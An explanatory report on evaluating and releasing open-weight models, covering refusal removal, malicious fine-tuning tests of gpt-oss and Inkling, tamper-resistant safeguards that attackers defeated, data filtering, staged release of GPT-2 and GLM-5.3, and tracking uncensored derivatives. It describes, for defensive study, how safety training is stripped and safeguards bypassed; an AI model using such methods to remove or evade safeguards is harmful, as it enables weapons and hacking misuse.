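Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on the knowledge questions multiplied by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after removing the safety training.

The smallest Llama 3 model tested answered about 55 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85 per cent. Suppose both models comply with 5 per cent of harmful requests after safety training, and with 95 per cent once that training is removed. If we score each model by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance, removal raises the small model's score from 0.03 to 0.52 and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A developer who tests only with the safeguards on could therefore release a series of increasingly capable models and see almost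 no change in the results.

The product is a rough estimate. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, and a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones, in which case the estimate is too high. The study covered only two model families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

They also found that the method used to remove safety training affects how well the model performs afterwards. Fine-tuned models typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on harmless trivia questions, while a method that edits the weights directly, without training, did no such damage. A tester who tries only one method may mistake the damage it did for a limit of the model.

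A paper published in July 2025 found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test a month later.

### Worst-case testing as a procedure

Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after the tester has removed its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it a necessary step before an open release. A tester should first decide which attacker the test represents, because a lone amateur and a well-funded laboratory will get different results from the same weights. The work then has three steps.

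1. **Remove the refusals in-house.** The tester alters a private copy, confirms that it refuses almost nothing, and checks that its general ability has survived. The copy needs at least as much protection as the original weights, since it would save a thief the trouble.
2. **Train for the dangerous domain.** A capable attacker might go beyond removing refusals and teach the model more biology or more hacking. The tester does the same, with the best methods available and with tools such as a web browser that an attacker would have.
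3. **Compare.** The altered model's scores mean little alone. The tester runs the same tests on the best open-weight models, which show what people can already download, on leading closed models, and where possible on human experts.

Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody else may find a better method after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Others listed in the *Framework* include merging it with another model, compressing it and training a second model on its answers.

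### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out all three steps on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

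In the first step they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability held up.

For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to solve expert problems, including finding errors in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it was still worse than human experts at debugging procedures. It scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests, where it was one point ahead. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On those, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time.

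To make the model better at hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but this made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time and giving up too early. On simulated networks, every model they tested, including o3, scored zero without hints.

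OpenAI judged these results against a threshold it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model was below "High" in both domains. Wallace and colleagues added that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released it.

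OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune the models it compared with gpt-oss, which biases the comparison against gpt-oss and makes the conclusion more cautious. Other limits have the opposite effect. OpenAI's training sets were fairly small, its tools were basic, and it had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and outsiders did only part of the testing. Even so, the paper gives enough detail for readers to dispute its conclusions, and few developers have published that much.

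### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and described the work in July 2026. Its staff ran tests on dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages involving text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI checked whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the models themselves.

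The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions provided no help beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and pointed out that people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in these domains.

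This test had more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's, but the published account is much less detailed. It gives no scores and does not name the models in the comparison, so readers cannot tell how close the results were and the next developer cannot use them as a baseline. The post describes training the models to comply but no further training in biology or hacking, so the second step of the procedure appears to be missing. That step raised gpt-oss's biology scores but had little effect on its hacking ability.

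Thinking Machines also reports that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability" on its tests, as the Safety Gap results would suggest. Removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge about the same but makes the model use it more often for someone who means harm.

### Whether small increases add up

Both companies relied on marginal risk. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model that is no better than one people already have prevents very little. But small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn.

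Measurement error makes this more likely. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several percentage points. A model that beats its predecessor by less than the margin counts as no advance. The next model is then compared with this slightly stronger one, and may also count as no advance.

The baseline also rose considerably between the two tests. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could make progress on a simulated network unaided. By July 2026, Kimi K3 sometimes completed AISI's whole simulated attack. The networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer could truthfully have argued throughout this period that its model was "no worse than existing open models", and that standard clearly allowed much more in 2026 than in 2025.

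Few developers report hostile fine-tuning tests, so a developer who shows that its model is no more dangerous than others is usually comparing it with models whose worst case nobody has published.

OpenAI had a second safeguard against this drift, since its "High" level stays the same when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Thinking Machines calls a finding of no advance "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance by being easy to customise. But it named no capability level at which it would withhold the weights, and said it planned to publish later the conditions under which it would stop.

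A fixed limit is harder to justify once someone else has released a downloadable model that exceeds it, because a developer who then withholds a similar model loses users and may prevent little harm. The limit is still worth having, because developers who judge each model only by the risk it adds to those already available would never have a reason to stop. A developer who releases a model that exceeds the limit should at least have to say so and defend the decision, which they would not have to do if they only had to compare it with recent models.

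### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

The worst case would be less bad if safety training were harder to remove. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so researchers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Several groups have tried to do this.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which suppresses dangerous knowledge in a finished model and then trains the model against simulated attackers. The paper reported that TAR held up against most of 28 test attacks, some lasting thousands of training steps. (In one step, the model adjusts its weights after seeing a small batch of examples.)

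Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated some of those tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), running three of the original attacks five times each with random variation between runs. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25 per cent on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, the same as guessing. In the original paper, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45 per cent. The best run matters most because an attacker can keep trying, and in the repeats the best run of every attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the score of the unprotected model.

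The format of the questions also affected the results. When the researchers put the test questions to an early version of the protected model in its normal chat format, it scored above 45 per cent before anyone had attacked it. The standard test had missed knowledge the model still had. TAR's developers then released a second version that fixed this, but it gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" and solved 4.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original model. A safeguard can look strong in a test of dangerous knowledge because the model has become bad at nearly everything.

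Qi and his co-authors recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

Later work suggests that the problem remains unsolved. *TamperBench* (2026) found that researchers still chose different attacks and measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. It offered a common test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simple attacks needing very little computing raised the success rate against recent defences from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent.

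### Removing an ability from a finished model

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability shortly before release would like to remove it without changing the rest of the model. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of the AI company Reflection tested whether existing methods can do this. They used knowledge of geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl, as harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. None of the methods both removed an ability selectively and kept it from coming back.

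In one experiment, researchers trained a model to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test. They then showed it possible answers from a weaker model and asked about each in turn. When the right answer was among them, the model picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the model without the refusal training. This shows that the knowledge survived. An attacker would have gained little here, though, because the weaker model's most frequent answer was right about as often overall as the answer picked this way.

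The Perl experiments are more worrying. The gentlest edits removed much of the model's skill at Perl without harming its other programming skills, which is what a developer would want. But all five models edited this way regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. Stronger edits tended to damage other skills before they had removed enough of the Perl skill.

Proud and Fram also found that any tester could make the mistake of testing the wrong copy of a model. Developers often train a model with very precise numbers and publish a version with rounded ones. Rounding can erase small changes to the weights, and in some of their early runs the loss of Perl ability looked 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the copy they had been training. A developer who tests the training copy may therefore overestimate the safeguard in the published model.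 The test should use the exact file that will be released.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most promising results come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version they discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In another they also used a small classifier, trained to recognise dangerous documents, so that they could keep the harmless flagged ones in the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

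The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly defeated one of the safeguards added after training. This may be the most useful finding for a model that thousands of well-meaning people will adapt.

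The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and his co-authors note that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get. The benchmark they used and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and those texts were fairly harmless. Nobody yet knows how much an attacker would have to spend on dangerous material.

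The filtered models still did well on a test that supplied the relevant passage with each question. Adding a second safeguard after training lowered their scores, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents. An attacker who already has the documents may not need much help from the model, although a capable model could still explain them and correct mistakes.

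The experiment also used small models that had not learned to hold a conversation, and it measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Results were less encouraging for gpt-oss, a larger model from OpenAI. OpenAI had filtered harmful material from its training data and roughly halved the text from several biology collections, but Wallace and colleagues found that the halving had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. This does not contradict the results for the small models, because halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it.

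*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions the explanation of those results. In its experiments, rewriting an unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form left its answers unchanged but made it relearn the material more slowly than a filtered model. Slow relearning can therefore be caused by either missing knowledge or the form of the weights. A tester who sees a model resist one kind of fine-tuning should try others before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

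Newer work tries to filter more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. In its summary of research in this area, *DETER* (2026) reports that such filtering preserves more of the knowledge developers want to keep and works better as models grow. *DETER* itself tests using the dangerous text throughout pretraining to make the model harder to teach that subject later.

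Thinking Machines sees two ways filtering might fail in more capable models. A model that reasons well may work out what the filter removed, and the boundary between dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too unclear for a filter to separate them. Filtering suits biology, where much depends on specific findings in particular documents. Hacking depends more on general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks. gpt-oss lacked these skills in OpenAI's tests, and every developer is trying to improve them. Filtering can't remove them from a model that people want to use for programming.

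## Stage access before the weights go out

Filtering the training data does little to limit a model's skill at hacking, and laboratory tests cover only what the testers think to try. A developer can learn more by letting outsiders use the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue.

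The order matters because a discovery helps only if the developer can still act on it. Suppose a customer finds that a model refuses to write ransomware in English but will write it when asked in Welsh. While the weights are private, the developer can block such requests, retrain the model or cancel the release. If the customer finds the problem a week after publication, the developer can correct only its own copy and the next model. Every reversible stage therefore has to come before publication and last long enough for its results to affect the decision to publish.

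### What each stage can show

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers: a few named organisations use the model on the developer's servers | Which dangerous abilities it has, how experts get past its refusals, and which flaws in other people's software need fixing first | Almost everything. The developer can end the tests, retrain the model or cancel the release |
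| Limited API: invited customers | Whether the refusals obstruct legitimate work, and whether the filters and logs work | The developer can close accounts, change the filters and replace the model |
| General monitored API: anyone who signs up | What a large and varied public asks for, and how often people attempt misuse while someone can see them | The same, though customers who have built products on the model will object |
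| Hosted fine-tuning: customers train the model on the provider's servers | What customers turn the model into, and how much of the safety training survives | The developer can delete the altered versions and stop the service |
| Weights: anyone can download them | How people use and alter the model unobserved, to the extent that they reveal it | Nothing in the copies. The developer can only apply the lesson to its next model |

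Most of these stages appear in the plan Thinking Machines described in July 2026. Defenders get the model early so they can find and patch weaknesses in their own systems, much as a researcher reports a software flaw to the vendor before telling the public. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model, for instance to build a tool that detects attacks. The public gets monitored access before the weights come out, so the company can see what kinds of misuse to prepare for.

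Hosted fine-tuning gives the best preview of the derivatives people will make later. It also allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. A provider's checks can miss harmful training examples, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A cautious developer would offer the service to vetted customers first. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning under the name Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this stage.

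Safety researchers often need white-box access, which lets them examine the weights themselves. The developer can provide this on its own machines and end it later. Sending researchers a copy instead creates the risk that the weights will leak, as LLaMA's did after Meta shared them with researchers.

API filters can make these stages misleading. If they stop most attacks, the logs will show few successes, and the developer will learn little about how the model behaves without filters, which is how people will download it. At least some of the vetted testers should therefore work with the filters off. The developer should count a fault found through the API as fixed only once the correction is in the weights.

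### GPT-2 and release by size

For a single set of weights, every reversible stage of release has to come before publication, while the developer holds the only copies. During that period, the developer can give access through an API, audits on its premises, or hosted fine-tuning. It can also stage a release across several models by publishing weaker ones before stronger ones.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it announced the model in four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and its academic partners studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. In November,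 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI could have stopped after any of the four steps, but it could not have withdrawn a size that it had already published. Releasing the weights let it see how people used a downloadable model when nobody could log their requests, which no API can show. But the evidence always came from a weaker model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. A 774-million-parameter model may be useless for some harmful purpose that a model twice its size could serve. Finding no harm from small models is even less reassuring now, because removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in more capable models.

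If a staged release is slow, other people can also publish a similar model before it finishes. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published a reproduction of the largest GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Developers still publish families of models in several sizes, so they could combine the two approaches by keeping the largest model on an API while they watch what people do with the weights of a smaller one. To learn much from this, they would need to leave months between releasing the two sets of weights.

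### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Wagner has a connection to Z.ai, because Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with the company that acknowledges his advice.

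Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Tsinghua and Nankai universities took part in the testing, along with six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, so much of the partners' work must have come before 14 August. Axios credits the discoveries to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

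Paying customers also had access before the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article written during the delay, lists subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month and an API at $4.40 per million output tokens. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published later that year, describes a sequence of vetted partners first, then wider access and the API, and finally the weights. If all of this happened within two weeks of the announcement, the stages were very short or overlapped.

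Sources disagree about when the weights came out. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, says Z.ai published them on 25 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report of 29 August, says Z.ai announced them on the evening of 28 August. The earlier date probably comes from Hugging Face's record of the repository, *GLM-5.3*, which gives 25 August as the creation date. An uploader can create a repository privately and open it later, so 28 August is the better date for the public release. Anyone dating a release should note when the public could first download the files, because the repository's creation date may be earlier.

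The model's size and licence are also easy to confuse with those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative that Z.ai released with 321 billion parameters and the standard MIT licence. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters for the larger model, which has its own licence.

DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of Flash, a smaller model in the same family, while those of GLM-5.3 were still due. Flash had first appeared anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. How much the early release weakened the effect of the delay depends on how good Flash is at hacking, which can't be judged from Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.3.

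### The scores behind the delay

The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with closed models on three tests of hacking ability. The last column below is for Mythos 5, which is Anthropic's Fable 5 without cyber safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. The model card lists the figures in that column under Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
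|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed out of 869, with a shorter and a longer time limit | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, from a single run, which could easily be chance. On the two tests of building attacks, it scored well below Mythos 5 but more than doubled the scores of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to noze, the time limits on ExploitGym are not clock time, because Z.ai adjusted them for each model's typical speed, and Z.ai's notes do not list the Anthropic model among those it ran on that test. The gap between the last two columns is therefore less certain than the gain over GLM-5.2.

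The model card calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on practice tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI's article reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at building attacks. Such a surprise is a strong reason to test a finished model again before publishing it.

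GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. The GLM-5.2 weights had been public since June, so a group with enough computing power and training skill could have tried to produce a similar improvement without waiting for Z.ai. Because few groups could do this, the delay still affected most potential attackers.

### Which safeguards survived publication

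Z.ai told reporters that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It said it also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.

Of Z.ai's safeguards, only the training is in the weights. Screening, monitoring and user verification happen on the company's servers. Z.ai acknowledged on 14 August that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model. After 28 August, someone denied trusted access could download the model and try to remove its refusals. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, later got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts without altering the weights.

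The licence also gives Z.ai a legal control. Its terms are close to those of the MIT licence and allow people to run, alter, share and sell the model. One condition applies to companies that offer the model to others as a hosted service. If such a company and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the condition does not apply to finished products with the model built in, or to services that only relay requests to another host.

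This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which are the hosts most likely to already have logs, filters and staff to investigate abuse. Neither a small host with no safeguards nor a person with a private copy has to undergo review. According to Hugging Face's record, users can download the files without asking for approval.

### What two weeks could show

Two weeks is enough for a good deal of testing. Researchers have removed the safety training from large models in under an hour, so Z.ai had time to do the same to a copy of GLM-5.3, rerun the hacking tests and compare the results with those of other downloadable models. It also had time to collect the methods its partners and customers had found for getting past the model's refusals, retrain the model to resist them and test the new version. It could have run the long attack tests in parallel over a few days.

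The flaws the partners found would have been harder to deal with in that time. If the maintainers of the 269 projects had learned of all 2,436 flaws on 14 August, they would have needed to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out. Some maintainers presumably had earlier warning. Even after a maintainer writes a fix, users have to install it, which can take months. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the stage made anyone. Z.ai would also need to show how many of the serious flaws had fixes in use by 28 August.

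Anthropic gave an early model of this class, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The programme began in April, so those defenders had more than four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public.

Two weeks was also too short for outside assessments to be published in time to inform the decision. CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Earlier testing is possible, since British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 just before its weights were released. A developer who wants earlier testing has to give evaluators early access and agree with them on a date for their results.

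IT之家 reports that Z.ai described the fortnight as an additional and comprehensive safety evaluation, but the model card contains no results from it. The card gives scores on coding, office work and hacking, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran the tests. It does not give a refusal rate, the results of any test with the safeguards removed, or the number of customers who tried to misuse the API, and it does not describe any changes Z.ai made as a result of the evaluation.

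### How much a quiet API phase proves

Suppose a developer monitors 1,000,000 sessions on its API and finds no serious misuse. If such misuse occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in a million independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in a million, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 per million. For any number of sessions without a case, the upper limit is about three divided by that number.

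A rate of 3 per million sessions may still be too high. If people use the published model for 100 million sessions, that rate would mean 300 cases of serious misuse. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises every case. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6 per million.

Sessions by the same person aren't independent either. Suppose the million sessions came from 20,000 customers, and that whether misuse occurs depends mainly on who the customer is. The developer has then observed 20,000 people, so the upper limit on the share of customers who misuse the model is 3 in 20,000, or about one in 6,700.

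The most serious problem is that the figure covers only people who know that the provider can read their requests. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid the API and wait for the weights, and collecting more sessions does not bring such people into the sample. An anonymous trial like that of Ox Alpha has the same problem, because its users knew that their requests went to somebody else's server, even though they did not know who had made the model.

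Misuse seen during the API phase is much more informative than its absence. If customers attempt fraud while someone can see them, others will presumably attempt it in private. Wording that defeats the refusals through the API may well work on the downloaded model too, where there is no filter to catch it. A developer should use the API phase mainly to look for faults and treat a lack of reported misuse as weak evidence that publication is safe.

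### Rules for moving to the next stage

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has the most explicit decision rule, though Z.ai helped write it and has an interest in rules that its own releases can satisfy. The framework sorts models into three zones. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions, the model is in the green zone and its developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms, so the developer restricts or stages access. A model in the red zone has crossed a red line in an area such as hacking or biology, and the developer suspends the release.

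To judge the level of risk, the developer considers four things together:

- where and how people will run the model;
- who might misuse it;
- what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

Reviewers using the framework make an overall judgement rather than calculate a score, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A companion document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory defines the red lines. The framework's fourth consideration is also hard to apply to downloadable weights, because a country with well-defended hospitals and banks may be able to absorb a risk that another cannot, but both get the weights on the same day.

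A model is in the yellow zone because its risks are tolerable only with certain controls, and publication removes many of them. So before the weights are released, something has to move the model into the green zone, such as a reassuring worst-case test or wide installation of security fixes. The framework sets no standard for how much evidence is enough, so a developer can treat the yellow zone as a waiting period that always ends in publication.

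Other parts of the framework are easier to check. Under one, developers should set a lower limit on dangerous ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse open-weight models and fewer controls remain. Under another, they should test again whenever the form of release changes. Moving from an API to published weights is such a change, so results from the API phase are not enough by themselves.

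The framework presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access, without saying which zone the model was in. According to the framework, Z.ai published the weights only after completing safety evaluations and preparations. The cited source is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, the first day of the delay, when Z.ai could describe its plans but not the evaluations' findings.

Thinking Machines has a simpler rule: at each step, choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The stages do not have to end in publishing the weights, and a model that is too risky now may become acceptable as defences improve. But the company has not settled what evidence justifies the next step, what should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. In July it said it planned to publish access criteria and stop conditions.

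Until developers agree on better rules, a developer can write down three things before giving the first outsider access: the results that would stop the release, the person or board with authority to stop it, and the findings it will publish whatever the outcome. Reviewers can then check the developer's decision by comparing what happened with this record.

### Waiting, selling and promising a date

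Critics of staged release object that bad actors can simply wait, and a two-week delay does barely hinder them. The delay is useful only for what other people do in the meantime, such as fixing software or correcting the model, so it should be long enough for that work. It also holds back defenders, who want the weights too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used the downloadable GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after leading American models had refused to help. Z.ai argued more generally that small security teams and open-source developers should have tools as good as those that closed providers give to a few organisations. Giving such teams early access reduces the harm from waiting, but it doesn't help defenders the developer doesn't know about.

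Another objection is that offering the API first is good for sales. Anyone who wants the model has to pay its developer until the weights are released and other hosts can compete on price. Z.ai had released its previous model in the same order. Subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, before its weights were available, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). CAISI dates the release of the weights to 16 June.

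A developer may delay releasing the weights for commercial reasons, so a delay doesn't by itself show caution. The delay can still produce useful evidence, because paying customers generate the logs the developer needs to study. But if the developer reports no findings from that period, outsiders can't tell whether it was a safety evaluation or only a period of exclusive sales.

A promised date also makes it harder to postpone the release at the end of the delay. Z.ai said on the first day roughly when it would release the weights, and it met that schedule. It would have done so if the evaluation had found nothing serious, but also if it had never been prepared to postpone. Once customers and investors expect a date, missing it is embarrassing, and staff who find a problem late will be under pressure to call it minor.

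Announcing a release date in advance helps defenders prepare. Security researchers often tell a software vendor when they will publish a flaw, because a deadline makes the vendor hurry, and maintainers can plan their fixes around the date of a model's release. A developer can keep that benefit and remain free to postpone by announcing the earliest possible date together with the conditions for meeting it, such as "Not before 28 August, and only if the altered model stays below our limit on these tests."

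## Count and follow derivatives on hosting platforms

Once the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, Z.ai's logs covered only the customers of its own API. The best remaining evidence of what other people did with the model is on the platforms where they upload their versions. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and anyone can read their records through its API, so a monitor can count derivatives without help from the people who made them. But those people write most of each record, and they can leave parts blank or fill them in wrongly.

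### What the platform records

Unsloth AI's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* is a well-labelled derivative. It is a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Tags on its page give the task (text generation), the languages (English and Chinese), the file format and the architecture. The licence field contains "glm-5.3", as it does on Z.ai's own *GLM-5.3* page, so readers of either page can tell that the model has its own terms.

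Hugging Face's API returns the same information in a structured form. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected it for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The most useful item for a monitor is the declared lineage, a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent model's name. Uploaders can also declare that a model is a quantized copy, a merge (the combined weights of several models) or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model).

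| Field | What a monitor can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base model | The parent, and often the kind of change | Parents that the uploader left out or named falsely |
| Name and tags | Words such as "uncensored" that uploaders use to attract users | Altered models with neutral names |
| Licence | The terms the uploader says apply | Terms of the parent model that the uploader dropped |
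| Creation date | The order in which models appeared | The day the public could first download the files. Models from before 2 March 2022 all have that date |
| Downloads | Rough popularity, over 30 days or all time | The number of users, and copies from other places |
| Model card (a free-text description) | The method and purpose, if the uploader explains them | About a third of all models, which have no card |

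Download counts are easy to misread. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and publishes nothing about individual users. A monitor therefore cannot infer the number of users from the count. Of the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study, 837 show no download count.

Download counts are still good for deciding where to look first, because a few models get most of the downloads. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, cite a finding that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads. A monitor should add up the downloads of a derivative and all its copies before dismissing it as unpopular, since the original upload may be the least used version.

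A search of Hugging Face misses copies on other platforms. dealignai's *GLM 5.3 CRACK Abliterated NVFP4* (2026), an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, is on Hugging Face, but many people get such models through Ollama, a program that lets users install models from its own library with one command. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models, and found that 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while only 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Models that a company or a criminal group fine-tunes for its own use may never appear on any platform.

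### How the records form a family tree

A monitor can build a family tree by linking each model to the parent it declares. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, whose tree had 147 members. The original had 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had descendants, which extended the tree to five generations.

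A merged model has two or more parents, so a family with merges is a network rather than a strict tree. A monitor who follows only one parent of each merge will miss some descendants. Compressed copies matter less for tracing later generations, because people seldom build on them, but they matter a great deal for counting how many places offer the model.

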